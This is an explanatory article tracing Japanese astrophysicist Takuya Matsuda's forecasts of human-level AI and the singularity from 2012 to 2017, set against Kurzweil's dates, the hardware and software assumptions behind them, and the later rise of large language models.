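# Takuya Matsuda's forecasts of human-level AI and the singularity

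## Matsuda's publications of 2012 to 2015 and Kurzweil's two dates

Takuya Matsuda (born 1943) is a Japanese astrophysicist who, after retiring, helped introduce Japanese readers to the technological singularity. The idea is that machines will one day become far more intelligent than people, and that no one can foresee the course of history after that. Since 2012 Matsuda has written and lectured about when this might happen. Two forecasts by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, recur in that work: 2029 for AI that can match a human being, and 2045 for the singularity. Matsuda has also put forward dates of his own, including in 2015, when he raised the possibility of a singularity starting in Japan in the 2020s.

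The abstract of Matsuda's 2015 keynote for the security conference Code Blue, *The Singularity is Near*, comes with a year-by-year account of his career. He was born in Osaka, received his doctorate from Kyoto University in 1970 and taught aeronautical engineering there. He moved to a chair at Kobe University in 1992 and retired in 2006 as professor emeritus. His fields were cosmology, relativity, astrophysics, fluid dynamics and computer simulation. He also criticised pseudoscience and served as president of the group Japan Skeptics. He was about 70 when his first book on AI appeared, but he was not new to speculation about the long-term future. Univ Journal, a Japanese newspaper for schools, lists among his books *Positive and Negative Utopia*, a study of the future of mankind.

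### What the dates are dates of

In the Code Blue abstract, Matsuda distinguishes narrow AI, which serves one purpose, such as playing chess, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which serves general purposes. AGI, often called "human-level AI", usually means AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks a human can. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the human level, and the singularity is the time when superintelligence appears and sets off explosive growth in science and technology. Matsuda proposes his own term, "pre-singularity", for the years before 2045.

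In the Turing test, devised by the British mathematician Alan Turing, a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Matsuda (2014), in *2045年問題* ("The Year 2045 Problem"), a paper for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, presents the test as a way of finding out whether a machine is conscious. In the same passage he defines "strong AI", a term he takes from the philosopher John Searle, as AI with consciousness, and then treats "strong" and "general" as synonyms. In that paper, 2029 is therefore the date for a machine that can pass as human in conversation, for a conscious machine and for a generally capable one.

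A machine could achieve one of those without the others. Matsuda later distinguished them on a panel that Inoue, Saito and colleagues (2017) published as *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"?*. He used "strong" and "weak" for AI with and without consciousness, and "general" and "specialised" for its range, and stressed that even unconscious AI could bring about a singularity. Anyone checking his earlier dates has to choose which meaning to use.

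### How Kurzweil arrives at 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil starts from Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two. Kurzweil treats this as one case of a wider "law of accelerating returns", under which technology in general improves exponentially. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, complains that people have always expected the future to be much like their present. In Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*, he says that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the 21st century will bring 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years, while smooth growth gives about 14,800. Both calculations assume that "progress" is a quantity with a rate and that the doubling continues for a hundred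 years.

None of this gives a year for the singularity yet. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's claims, traces the word "singularity" to the point at which a mathematical function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. An exponential curve has no such point. It is finite at every date and has much the same shape everywhere, so Kurzweil has to pick a height on the curve and call that the singularity.

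AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument for 2045 in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Kurzweil estimates that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That spending is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ computations per second, which is also his estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ computations per second. The same annual spending would then buy 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all living human brains. Kurzweil judges that the change in human capability will not be deep enough to count as the singularity in the early 2030s but will be by the mid-2040s, so he sets the date at 2045.

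A billionfold gain between those two periods is about 30 doublings, so the computing that $1,000 buys must double every six months to fit them into 15 years. Moore's law at its usual pace is two to four times too slow. Kurzweil's forecast therefore requires the exponential growth itself to speed up, which he predicts.

Kurzweil reaches 2029 by different reasoning. This date requires much less hardware than his other date, only the equivalent of one brain, but he concedes that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and that someone must also work out the software of intelligence. He expects this to come from reverse-engineering the brain. According to AI Impacts, he reasons that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases both double about once a year, and that working models follow close behind the data, so computers should pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.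 Kurzweil made a bet on 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his later, broader description of the milestone as AI able to "do everything that any human being can do".

The two dates have different weaknesses. For 2045, AI Impacts found no reason to set the threshold at a billion times human capacity, when the events Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s would already be disruptive. For 2029, the weakness is software. Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain is growing fast, but he never measures that growth in years or compares it with the growth of hardware, so his argument doesn't guarantee that the programs will be ready on time. Nakashima and Tsuda (2025), in *AIシステムの進化速度は指数関数を超えている* ("AI systems are evolving faster than exponentially"), make a similar objection to 2045, distinguishing faster chips from the programs that run on them. Their objection is fair to the 2045 calculation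 but less fair to Kurzweil's book as a whole, which does discuss software.

### Whose dates they are

When Matsuda gives one of Kurzweil's dates, he may be reporting Kurzweil's forecast, stating his own expectation, or arguing for the date. His published texts are good evidence of which he is doing, because they record his exact words, when he stood by them, and whom he credits. They are much weaker evidence of how confident he was. He gives no probability or range in either the 2012 article or the 2014 paper, and two pages on a startling idea leave little room to discuss any doubts he may have had.

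The earliest of these texts, *技術的特異点* ("Technological Singularity"), is a two-page article from July 2012 for the Osaka Science Museum, and it consists almost entirely of Kurzweil's predictions. Matsuda writes that Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test by the middle of the 2020s. He also reports Kurzweil's prediction that by mid-century medicine will have conquered most diseases, and people with computers linked to their brains will have more than a trillion times the intelligence of all humanity today. The article includes neither of Kurzweil's dates, 2029 and 2045. Its details also differ slightly from Kurzweil's 2005 book, which places the Turing test at the end of the 2020s and bases the 2045 date on a multiple of a billion. Matsuda calls Kurzweil's view "ultra-optimistic" and contrasts it with the films *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*, without taking a side. He gives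 his own judgment on a military subject, calling it a dangerous sign that American researchers were working on drones that would decide on their own when to fire.

The book *2045年問題* (Matsuda, 2013), subtitled "The Day Computers Surpass Humankind", followed within months. Some accounts date it to 2012, but the National Diet Library's catalogue lists it under January 2013. Its cover put Kurzweil's year in front of general readers, which did a lot to spread the date but is little evidence of whether Matsuda believed it. The catalogue's summary opens with "there is a theory" that computers will overtake humanity in 2045. This again reports the forecast without endorsing it, though the wording is a cataloguer's.

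In October 2014, nearly two years after Matsuda's book came out, few people in Japan still knew of the singularity and almost no one there was funding related research, according to Tsukamoto (2015). He wrote this in *編集にあたって* ("From the Editor"), his introduction to a special issue of the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan. He added that the idea was fairly familiar in the West, where related research received large sums of public and corporate money.

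Matsuda's 2014 conference paper, which reuses the book's title, attributes both dates to Kurzweil, who "predicts" that AI will pass the Turing test and become conscious around 2029 and that a singularity will occur around 2045. But Matsuda does more than report the dates. He organises the paper around them, covering first the fifteen years to 2029, then the years to 2045, then what lies beyond, and he promises to mix other people's arguments with his own thoughts. He would not have organised his view of the century around dates he thought worthless, but this does not show that he adopted them, since a writer can use a timetable to arrange a discussion without vouching for it.

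Matsuda gives his own view of the timetable in two places. In one, after citing Kurzweil's date of 2029, he adds that there is no need to take the year so strictly. He does not say whether he expects human-level AI earlier or later than that, and he gives no reason or alternative date.

The other passage concerns *Her*, an American film due to open in Japan that year, in which a man falls in love with Samantha, an assistant like Apple's Siri but much cleverer. Samantha exists only as a voice. She learns the man's character from their conversations and behaves as though she were conscious. Matsuda writes that he thinks this much is quite possible "今後15年以後", literally in the world from fifteen years on. As printed, the phrase gives a time, about 2029, from which such an assistant should be feasible, and sets no deadline. The wording is awkward enough, though, that he may have meant "within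 fifteen years". This forecast is Matsuda's own and the most testable one in these early texts. It is more modest than the one he attributes to Kurzweil, because Samantha only has to behave as if she were conscious.

Matsuda says that strong AI is still some way off and that in the meantime people can join themselves to weak AI, an arrangement he calls intelligence amplification. He imagines glasses or contact lenses that lay information over the world, and a virtual secretary who appears before the wearer's eyes. His example is chess, where he says a human and a computer working as a team could beat either one alone. He also repeats two more forecasts made by others. One is that half of existing jobs will be gone by the 2030s. The other, from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, is that the second half of the century will see "godlike" machines a trillion trillion times as intelligent as a person.

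By the end of 2014, Matsuda was attributing the 2045 date to more people than Kurzweil. He wrote *来たるべきシンギュラリティと超知能の驚異と脅威* ("Wonder and Horror of Coming Technological Singularity and Superintelligence"; Matsuda, 2014) for the same special issue, which is dated January 2015. In the English abstract, he writes that "many researchers" expect the singularity around 2045; in the Japanese, he writes only that many opinions favour that year. He is still reporting the date rather than giving it as his own forecast, but he now makes it sound like a consensus. Tsukamoto's introduction is more balanced, noting that many scholars around the world support the forecast and many dispute it.

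In the abstract, Matsuda defines the singularity as the point at which the capacity of AI exceeds that of all humans combined. By Kurzweil's calculations, machines match the raw computing capacity of all humans in the early 2030s, and in 2045 the hardware added in a single year has a billion times that capacity. Matsuda therefore attached Kurzweil's date of 2045 to a milestone that Kurzweil's hardware figures place more than a decade earlier. One could defend the pairing by assuming that software will lag behind hardware, but Kurzweil used a different argument to arrive at 2045.

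### Why the date mattered to him

Matsuda came to the singularity through concern about population and resources as well as enthusiasm for computers. The 2012 article opens with these concerns, and in the last chapter of the 2013 book he discusses *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 study of resource exhaustion, and weighs a shrinking society against a return to the Stone Age. He sets out the full argument in the 2014 paper. Human wealth, he argues, rests on fossil fuels and minerals that will run short within decades, because China, India and other large countries are developing quickly and the Earth is too small for everyone to live as the rich countries do. He dismisses a sustainable society running on renewable energy as a pipe dream, arguing that the universe and human society are both dynamic systems that cannot stand still. He concludes that by the end of the 21st century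 industrial civilisation will either have collapsed, leaving people in a new Stone Age, or have changed in kind, with humans becoming something more than human. The singularity is the border between ordinary humanity and this successor. He also considers outright extinction possible.

The end of the century is thus the only date in these texts for which Matsuda gives his own reasons. He argues that a society must either advance rapidly or collapse because none can stay perfectly still, but he rules out without argument that one could change slowly for a very long time. His reasoning also provides no evidence that the singularity will happen or when AI will arrive. If he is right about resources, it shows only that humanity needs a transformation before 2100 and so has a reason to want the singularity soon.

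He also had a national reason for wanting it. In a 2014 publication, he wrote that a conscious machine would begin like a baby and learn its values from whoever raised it. Westerners would give it Christian values and the Chinese would give it a Sinocentric outlook, and he thought either would put Japan at a disadvantage. Japan might therefore need to build its own strong AI with a "Yamato spirit". A year later, he named a decade for a singularity made in Japan.

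## Lectures and panels of 2015 to 2017 and the case for a singularity in the 2020s

In the autumn of 2015, Matsuda gave two different timetables. On 29 September he spoke in Tokyo at a "Singularity Summit" held by WIRED's Japanese edition for more than 600 people. According to *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a report on the advertising company Dentsu's news site, Dentsu-ho, he followed Kurzweil's roadmap, with AGI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. But in the abstract of his October keynote at Code Blue, Matsuda said he would discuss the possibility of a singularity from Japan in the 2020s, "much earlier than the year 2045".

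Matsuda probably had both a default timetable, which he took from Kurzweil, and a faster scenario that depended on Japanese engineers succeeding, so the different dates don't mean that he changed his mind in between. Speakers usually send in abstracts well before a conference, and this one includes Kurzweil's two dates as well as the earlier decade. Dentsu-ho's reporter writes that Matsuda "predicts" 2029 and 2045, which suggests he had adopted those dates, but the wording is a machine translation of the reporter's paraphrase. The 2020s are Matsuda's own suggestion, but he called it only a possibility and gave no probability in the abstract.

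He described much of the faster scenario at the WIRED summit too. He told the audience that the United States, Europe and Japan were investing in AI research in the ratio 100:10:1, and that countries left behind by the singularity would sink to the level of developing nations. "If this continues, Japan's defeat is certain," he said. He thought a few Japanese projects might reverse the situation, above all PEZY Computing, a supercomputer company led by a former radiologist, Motoaki Saito. The English version of Dentsu-ho's report attributes an appeal to "trigger the Singularity from Japan" to Saito, but the speaker was almost certainly Matsuda, because he goes on to say that "Mr. Saito" will build the hardware and that young people should write the software.

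The talk was therefore partly a recruiting speech, and a singularity ten years away makes a better pitch than one thirty years away. Matsuda may well have believed in the early date, but his enthusiasm on stage is poor evidence of how likely he thought it was. He also used the national theme in the title of a book, *人類を超えるAIは日本から生まれる* ("AI That Surpasses Humanity Will Be Born in Japan"), though the title gives no date.

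### The hardware

Saito's record was a reason to take his plans seriously. According to the second part of Dentsu-ho's report, Matsuda introduced him by saying that PEZY had built its first supercomputer in seven months and its second in four, and had then taken the top three places in the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by performance per watt.

Matsuda's case rested on two future machines. The first was an exascale supercomputer, which would perform 10¹⁸ calculations per second, about 100 times as many as Japan's K computer. Saito hoped to have it by 2020 if he could raise enough money. In his slides, Matsuda placed the second between 2020 and 2025 and gave it 10¹¹ cores, or separate processing units, with 10¹⁴ connections between them. These are roughly the numbers of neurons and synapses in a human brain. He rated this machine as equal to between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ brains.

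Saito's machine could bring the singularity forward because it would skip most of the growth in Matsuda's default timetable, which puts a machine equal to one human in 2029 and one that exceeds all humans combined in 2045. Going from one human to a billion takes about 30 doublings, and going to ten billion takes about 33. Fitting them into 16 years requires a doubling about every six months, the same pace that Kurzweil's hardware forecast needs. At the upper rating of 10¹⁰ brains, Saito's machine would reach the 2045 level between 2020 and 2025, 20 to 25 years early.

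Even the lower rating would put it far ahead of schedule. If capacity grows by a constant factor each year, from one brain in 2029 to 10¹⁰ in 2045, it passes 10⁷ in about 2040. The two ratings differ by a factor of a thousand, but growth at that pace covers the difference in only five years, so Matsuda didn't need a precise rating. He did need the rating to measure something relevant to intelligence, and it is less clear that it did.

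The lower figure, 10⁷, looks like a comparison of speed. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor core runs about a billion cycles a second. A machine with as many cores as the brain has neurons would therefore run roughly ten million times faster than the brain.

The upper figure is harder to explain. Dentsu-ho's news item *WIRED Hosts "Singularity Summit" to Explore AI and Humanity's Future* (2015) describes Saito's project as packing circuits equivalent to 7.3 billion human brains, about the world's population at the time, into six litres. But in his talk, as Dentsu-ho reported it, Saito said that the equivalent of one person's neurons and synapses could in theory fit into 800 cubic centimetres. Six litres would hold seven or eight blocks of that size, so each block would have to count as about a billion brains. The difference in speed accounts for a factor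 of perhaps ten million, which leaves a factor of a hundred unexplained, unless the two figures describe different designs.

It also isn't obvious that speed should count in this way. Saito (2017) himself remarked, in slides for the symposium *IoT/AI時代にむけたテクノロジー革新* ("Technological Innovation for the IoT and AI Era"), that a mouse's brain would not become more intelligent by running 100 times faster. He was arguing that a better supercomputer should handle more complex problems as well as finish old ones sooner. But his remark also applies to Matsuda's rating, because a machine running at ten million times the speed of a brain is superintelligent only if it is already running something as capable as a human mind.

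If it is, speed might be enough. A mind that did a century of thinking in a few minutes could transform science, as long as it didn't have to wait for experiments. To reduce that wait, Saito proposes in the same slides that an AI engine a thousand times faster than those of the time could draw up huge numbers of hypotheses, and a supercomputer a thousand times faster could test them in simulation. This would remove much of the waiting where scientists know the underlying laws well enough to simulate them, but other research would still need physical experiments.

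Saito's summit talk included a long-run trend in which processor performance rises a trillionfold between 1971 and 2011 and reaches 1,126 trillion times the 1971 level by 2021. These factors are 2⁴⁰ and 2⁵⁰, so he was assuming one doubling a year. At that pace, the 33 doublings needed for the second machine would take 33 years. To build it by 2025, he was counting on new techniques to beat the trend, including extremely thin chips stacked in layers and magnetic coupling, which lets the layers exchange data without wires.

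The most advanced processor on the roadmap in Matsuda's 2017 slides, planned for 2020, has about 16,000 cores and draws 640 watts. A brain-sized machine with 10¹¹ cores would need about six million of these processors, which would consume 4 gigawatts, the output of about four large nuclear reactors. Such a machine would therefore have needed far simpler cores, each closer to a single artificial neuron, and that would have required a largely new kind of computer.

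### The software

Even if the hardware had arrived on time, AGI would still have required a program that no one had written. Kurzweil estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second, or around 10¹⁶ per person. By that measure, Japan's K computer had enough power for one human mind in 2011, four years before Matsuda's talks, but no one had produced AGI on it.

Matsuda called this program the "master algorithm", meaning the general method by which the cerebral cortex learns. He hoped to find it through theories of the cortex such as the American engineer Jeff Hawkins's hierarchical temporal memory. Hawkins treats the cortex as many copies of one basic circuit, arranged in levels. Each copy learns which patterns tend to follow others, predicts the next one, and adjusts its connections when the prediction fails. Higher levels take their input from lower ones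 and so learn longer and more abstract sequences.

If Hawkins is right that the cortex repeats one circuit, a small team might discover it, and enough copies of it would produce human-level intelligence. Matsuda's staffing estimate makes sense on that assumption. In his slides, he allowed for 10 to 30 researchers working for 15 years, or 150 to 450 person-years, which is very little for a project meant to overtake American companies with a hundred times Japan's funds. If human intelligence instead depends on many different mechanisms, the estimate is far too low.

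Other speakers at the WIRED summit gave Matsuda some support. Yuji Ichisugi, of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, called the brain surprisingly simple and said that a network of only about 50 regions carries out the higher functions of the cortex. He had already written a learning algorithm, BESOM, based on the hypothesis that the cortex is one huge network for reasoning about probabilities. But according to Dentsu-ho, he regarded two problems as unsolved: working out the brain's algorithms, which amounts to finding the master algorithm, and making them efficient enough to run.

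Hiroshi Yamakawa, who headed an AI laboratory at the internet company Dwango, was taking a different approach, the "whole brain architecture". He planned to build a separate machine-learning module for each of several brain regions and connect the modules in a way modelled on the brain. This lets many groups work in parallel and doesn't require one algorithm to do everything, but someone has to know how the parts fit together. Matsuda put his hopes in this project as well as in Saito's supercomputer.

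A team that started in 2015 and followed Matsuda's fifteen-year schedule would finish in 2030, just after the decade in which he suggested the singularity might happen. To finish in the 2020s, the researchers would have to work faster than he planned or build on work that others had already done.

This timetable puts AGI at about 2030, almost exactly when Kurzweil expects it, but removes most of the 16 years he leaves between AGI and the singularity. In Kurzweil's forecast, machines need that time to grow. In Matsuda's scenario, a computer with the capacity of millions or billions of brains would already have existed for at least five years when the software arrived, so superintelligence could follow almost at once. This is a coherent argument for a singularity in about 2030, but it assumes that a program equal to one human could make good use of so much extra hardware, for example by running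 as billions of cooperating copies. Organising those copies may be a hard problem in itself.

Matsuda also showed his audience a poll of experts that was much less favourable to an early date. It gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by the 2020s and a 50% chance by some point between 2040 and 2050. A singularity requires human-level AI and more, so by these figures the chance of one in the 2020s was below 10%. The poll is consistent with calling the early date possible, but harder to reconcile with calling it likely.

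The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave similar figures at the WIRED summit. Dentsu-ho quotes him as putting the experts' median forecast at 2040 for AGI and 2060 for superintelligence, though he himself expected superintelligence to follow sooner after AGI, which put him closer to Matsuda than to the experts he cited. The reporter concluded that experts no longer debated whether AGI would come, only when. The median doesn't support that conclusion, because the half of respondents who didn't expect AGI by 2040 could include people who expected it never to arrive.

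In a book, Saito had expected an exascale computer by 2020 and the "pre-singularity" about ten years later, but by 2016 he thought this out of date. He told the interviewer Kentaro Watanabe that an exascale machine would be ready during 2018, that there was a good chance of the pre-singularity by 2025, and that the singularity would come by 2030. The 2025 date depended on public understanding continuing to grow and on support from the top of government. In his March 2017 slides, Saito repeated that an exascale machine was technically possible within 2018, but he gave no year for the singularity.

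Matsuda used "pre-singularity" for the whole period before 2045, whereas Saito used it for a state of society that he also called a "social singularity". In that state, productivity rises without limit, and medicine and technology free people from the problems of making a living. By dating it to 2025, Saito was forecasting enormous social change within ten years, a much bolder claim than it would be under Matsuda's definition. But Saito, who was to build the machines, put the singularity itself at 2030, a little later than the decade Matsuda had suggested.

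### The 2017 panel

Two years later Matsuda sounded more cautious about AGI. He was one of four guests on a panel at Dentsu, which the company published in two parts in December 2017. In the first part, Inoue and colleagues record him as saying that all existing AI was specialised, including AlphaGo, which had beaten the world's best Go players, and that general AI would be "extremely difficult" to achieve. It would require the master algorithm. He thought any nation with a monopoly on this algorithm would dominate the world politically, economically and militarily, and the company behind it would be worth more than 100 trillion yen, about $900 billion at the time.

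Matsuda gives no year for AGI or the singularity in the published discussion. Another panellist, the economist Tomohiro Inoue, expected the shift from specialised to general AI around 2030 and mentioned forecasts that machines would understand the meaning of words by 2025. Matsuda's silence may mean little, since the discussion was edited for a business audience, but it provides no evidence that he still held to the 2020s. His words "extremely difficult" aren't a retraction either. He had been asking for a master algorithm since 2015, and something very hard can still happen soon if enough talented people work on it. He told the panel that companies were already fighting over such people, and called this "brain capitalism".

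The only date Matsuda gave was for human immortality. In the second part, Inoue and colleagues quote his "personal outlook" that people will probably have become immortal by 2045, meaning that they would no longer die of natural causes. They could still die in accidents, so he expected a nation of "100 million total shut-ins" who stay at home for safety and live largely in virtual worlds. In 2012 he had reported Kurzweil's prediction that medicine would conquer most diseases by the middle of the century. Now he was making a stronger claim and presenting it as his own view. This is the clearest case in these lectures and panels of Matsuda adopting one of Kurzweil's dates, but the forecast is about medicine, and he gave no reasons for it.

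Matsuda's view on consciousness had also changed by the time of the panel. His 2014 conference paper gave 2029 as Kurzweil's date for conscious AI. This was a fair reading of Kurzweil, whose "strong AI" has all the mental functions of a human brain, including self-awareness, according to the opening article of Dentsu-ho's 2015 series. In Dentsu-ho's account of Matsuda's WIRED talk, both milestones depend only on ability. AGI has human-level intelligence and can pass the Turing test, and superintelligence surpasses all of humanity combined. In 2017 he made the implication explicit, telling the panel that even AI without consciousness could bring about the singularity.

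The milestone is easier to reach without the requirement of consciousness. General AI of some kind must arrive no later than conscious general AI, and it could arrive much sooner. Anyone who thinks machines can never be conscious would have to reject the 2029 forecast as Matsuda reported it in 2014, but could accept the version he was using by 2017.

Dropping consciousness also makes the forecast easier to check, because researchers have no agreed test for consciousness but can observe whether a machine does the work that people do. In 2014 Matsuda had treated the Turing test as a way to find out whether a machine was conscious. After the change, the test only had to measure ability, and holding a convincing conversation is just one of the many abilities that general intelligence requires. The change did not remove the difficulty of making AI general, which Matsuda stressed in 2017.

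Matsuda's reason for wanting Japan to compete also no longer depended on machines being conscious. In 2014 he had worried about which culture would bring up a conscious machine. By 2017 he worried about who would own the master algorithm, and a machine would give its owner just as much power whether or not it was conscious.

Another panellist, Kazunori Saito (not the supercomputer builder), said that Matsuda was convinced the singularity was coming, but that "surprisingly, many AI researchers" argued it would not happen. He didn't name them or give their reasons. Matsuda replied that a prominent Japanese researcher, whom he also didn't name, had said general AI should be banned. He thought the professor was not well enough informed. People who fear general AI imagine a conscious machine that rules over humans, he said, but an unconscious one could cause the singularity just as well. He added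 that if Japan banned the research, the United States, China and others would continue it.

This is a reasonable argument against a ban in Japan alone, but the point about consciousness does little to answer someone who wants a ban on safety grounds, because an unconscious machine could also be dangerous. The argument also doesn't address the researchers Kazunori Saito had asked about, who doubted that the singularity would happen at all. A race between countries shows only that many people will try to build general AI. To answer the researchers, Matsuda needed some evidence that the master algorithm was within reach, and he offered none in his reply. Saito did not press him, and said that whether the singularity arrived was not the core issue.

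## Matsuda's comments on large language models and ChatGPT

Searches in Japanese and English found no dated comment by Matsuda on ChatGPT or any other large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. His latest dated remarks are from the panel that Inoue and colleagues published on 15 December 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out.

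Matsuda has probably commented on LLMs somewhere. In 2015 Dentsu-ho described him as the host of the "Singularity Salon", which had inspired the WIRED summit, and it would be odd if someone so involved in the subject had said nothing about ChatGPT. But until a dated remark is found, there is no basis for saying whether LLMs led him to change his dates for AGI or the singularity.

Matsuda's column for Univ Journal, which has no clear date, doesn't discuss large language models or ChatGPT. In it he compares the turmoil he expects with the last years of the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that fell in 1868. He expects little from governments, bureaucrats and large corporations, and more from young people. The footnotes explain exascale computing and two brain projects, one to reproduce the human brain on a supercomputer and one to work out how it functions. These were his themes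 in 2015, so the column probably dates from around then.

### The route that language models took

In 2015, Matsuda listed three routes to AGI: copying the neocortex (the brain's outer layer, which handles most higher thought), deep learning, and classical engineering. He called deep learning fashionable but put his hopes in copying the neocortex.

LLMs came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, explained LLMs to a Japanese government council four months after ChatGPT's release (Matsuo, 2023, *第15回『新しい資本主義実現会議』提出資料*, "Submission to the 15th Meeting of the Council for the Realization of New Capitalism"). He traced them to the transformer, a deep learning method that Google researchers invented in 2017. OpenAI used the transformer to build GPT-3, released in 2020, and then tuned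 GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5 for conversation to make ChatGPT. Matsuo also described a "scaling law" that larger models perform better.

The units of a neural network are loosely modelled on neurons, but the transformer's inventors did not design it by working out how the cortex learns. They published the design in June 2017, six months before the Dentsu panel appeared. Matsuda had little reason at the time to see the transformer as a rival to the master algorithm. According to Matsuo, LLMs became a major topic among researchers only in the summer of 2020, after GPT-3.

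### Why the route matters even if the dates hold

Slides from a 2025 seminar at Japan's Ministry of Finance give a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superintelligence will arrive in about 2030 or 2031. Nothing links Matsuda to this forecast, but it is close to the date of about 2030 that his faster scenario of 2015 implied. If Altman is right, Matsuda's timing in that scenario will look very good, but his explanation of how it would happen will look much worse.

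Matsuda's explanation began with a discovery by a small team, which fits the history of LLMs fairly well, as the paper that introduced the transformer had only eight authors. But turning their idea into ChatGPT took far more money than he had allowed for. Matsuo puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at a trillion yen. Matsuda hoped that a few talented people could make up for Japan's much smaller budget by finding the right algorithm. But if performance depends heavily on model size, a country with a hundredth of the money is at a serious disadvantage even when it knows the algorithm.

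He also expected a monopoly on the algorithm to bring world dominance. Google's researchers invented the transformer and published it, and another company used it to build ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months. Google responded by declaring a "code red", or internal emergency. Inventing the method did not secure Google's lead even in its own industry. This doesn't rule out a future monopoly, but suggests that one would depend on computing power, data and engineering skill as well as the algorithm.

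LLMs also run on different hardware from the machine Matsuda looked forward to, which would have a core for each neuron. They use graphics processors, which do arithmetic on large tables of numbers. This difference affects how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI. In his faster scenario, it could follow almost immediately because the giant computer would already exist when its software was ready. But companies that train LLMs enlarge their models as they acquire more computers, so they have no such machine sitting unused.

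Some of that reserve may exist anyway, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. A company that had just trained a human-level model could use the same computers to run a very large number of copies. Matsuda's sudden jump could therefore still happen, but it would begin with many human-level minds rather than one enormous mind.

### How much of the master algorithm survives

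On a more favorable reading of these events, Matsuda was right that a single method could achieve a great deal, and wrong only in thinking that the way to find it was to study the cortex. A transformer resembles Hawkins's picture of the cortex, since it is a stack of layers with nearly the same design and learns by predicting the next piece of text. This reading is an inference from Matsuda's earlier views, and he is not known to have made the argument himself.

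The resemblance is limited because Hawkins's circuits never stop learning, whereas ChatGPT learns during training and its connections then stay fixed while people use it. If the master algorithm requires lifelong learning, LLMs don't have that algorithm, and someone who holds Matsuda's 2017 view could reasonably say that the main discovery is still to come.

The Ministry of Finance slides quote Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Hinton said he had meant his networks to resemble the human brain, but generative AI made him think they might be better than it. If Matsuda agreed, he could bring forward his date for AGI, because he would no longer have to wait for neuroscientists to work out the cortex. But even a very impressive chatbot would give him little reason to change the date if he still thought that AGI required the cortex's own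 method.

### ChatGPT by Matsuda's earlier definitions

His older writings do not show which of these he would choose, because his definitions changed. In his 2012 article, Matsuda divided AI into weak AI, which has a special purpose, and strong AI, which is conscious. ChatGPT fits neither category well, because its uses are too broad for a special purpose but do not show that it is conscious. Matsuo lists conversation, translation, summarising, numerical work, writing prose and programs, brainstorming and role play among these uses, and a user can switch between them just by changing the instructions.

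In his 2014 paper, Matsuda required general AI to be conscious, a standard that would be hard for ChatGPT to meet. The Turing test definition in Dentsu-ho's report of his 2015 talk is much easier to meet, and it makes fluent conversation look like strong evidence that AGI is near. That wording may be the reporter's, though.

By 2017, Matsuda judged AI systems by how many different things they could do, which made AlphaGo specialised. That standard is probably the best guide to how he would have judged ChatGPT. By that measure, ChatGPT was a big step towards general AI, but this doesn't indicate when he would have expected general AI to arrive.

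### The objection from fluent language

Many people object to treating a chatbot's fluency as a sign that AGI is near. According to slides from an event held by the Engineering Academy of Japan (2026), generative AI imitates the computation that underlies human language and should not be mistaken for anything more. The slides describe a neural network as memorising frequent patterns and events that occur together, and generalising from them. They also state that AI has no consciousness, emotions or true creativity, and that current systems cannot form independent opinions.

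No reply from Matsuda is known, but the point about consciousness would not trouble someone with his 2017 views. The objection that these systems only compute also applies to a program running the master algorithm. If computation can't produce general intelligence, then neither deep learning nor his favoured route can.

The objection is stronger as a point about evidence. A person who speaks fluently can usually also plan, learn from mistakes and handle objects, so people take fluency as a sign of these other abilities. But developers train an LLM directly on language, so it can become fluent long before it can do the rest. This is a good reason not to infer AGI from conversation alone, but a weaker argument against systems that also act on what they write. The Engineering Academy of Japan's own slides describe AI that connects to other software and runs and checks tasks automatically. Anyone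 arguing that AGI is near should rely on how well systems do that kind of work.

According to the Ministry of Finance slides, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks the present mechanism of LLMs may not be enough by itself for AGI, but expects AGI within a few years to a decade. The slides also print his name over a second forecast, apparently by mistake, but the doubt about LLMs matches what he has often said in public and is close to Matsuda's position in 2017. A forecaster can believe that LLMs lack something essential and still expect AGI soon, so a remark by Matsuda criticising ChatGPT, even one with a known date, would not reveal his timetable unless he also named a year.

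## How the forecasts compare with events

Matsuda gave years for his forecasts but hardly any probabilities, so no one can score them in the usual way, by comparing stated probabilities with results. One such measure checks whether events happen as often as the forecaster said they would. For example, about 70 of every hundred events given a 70% chance should happen. Another, the Brier score, rates a single prediction by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

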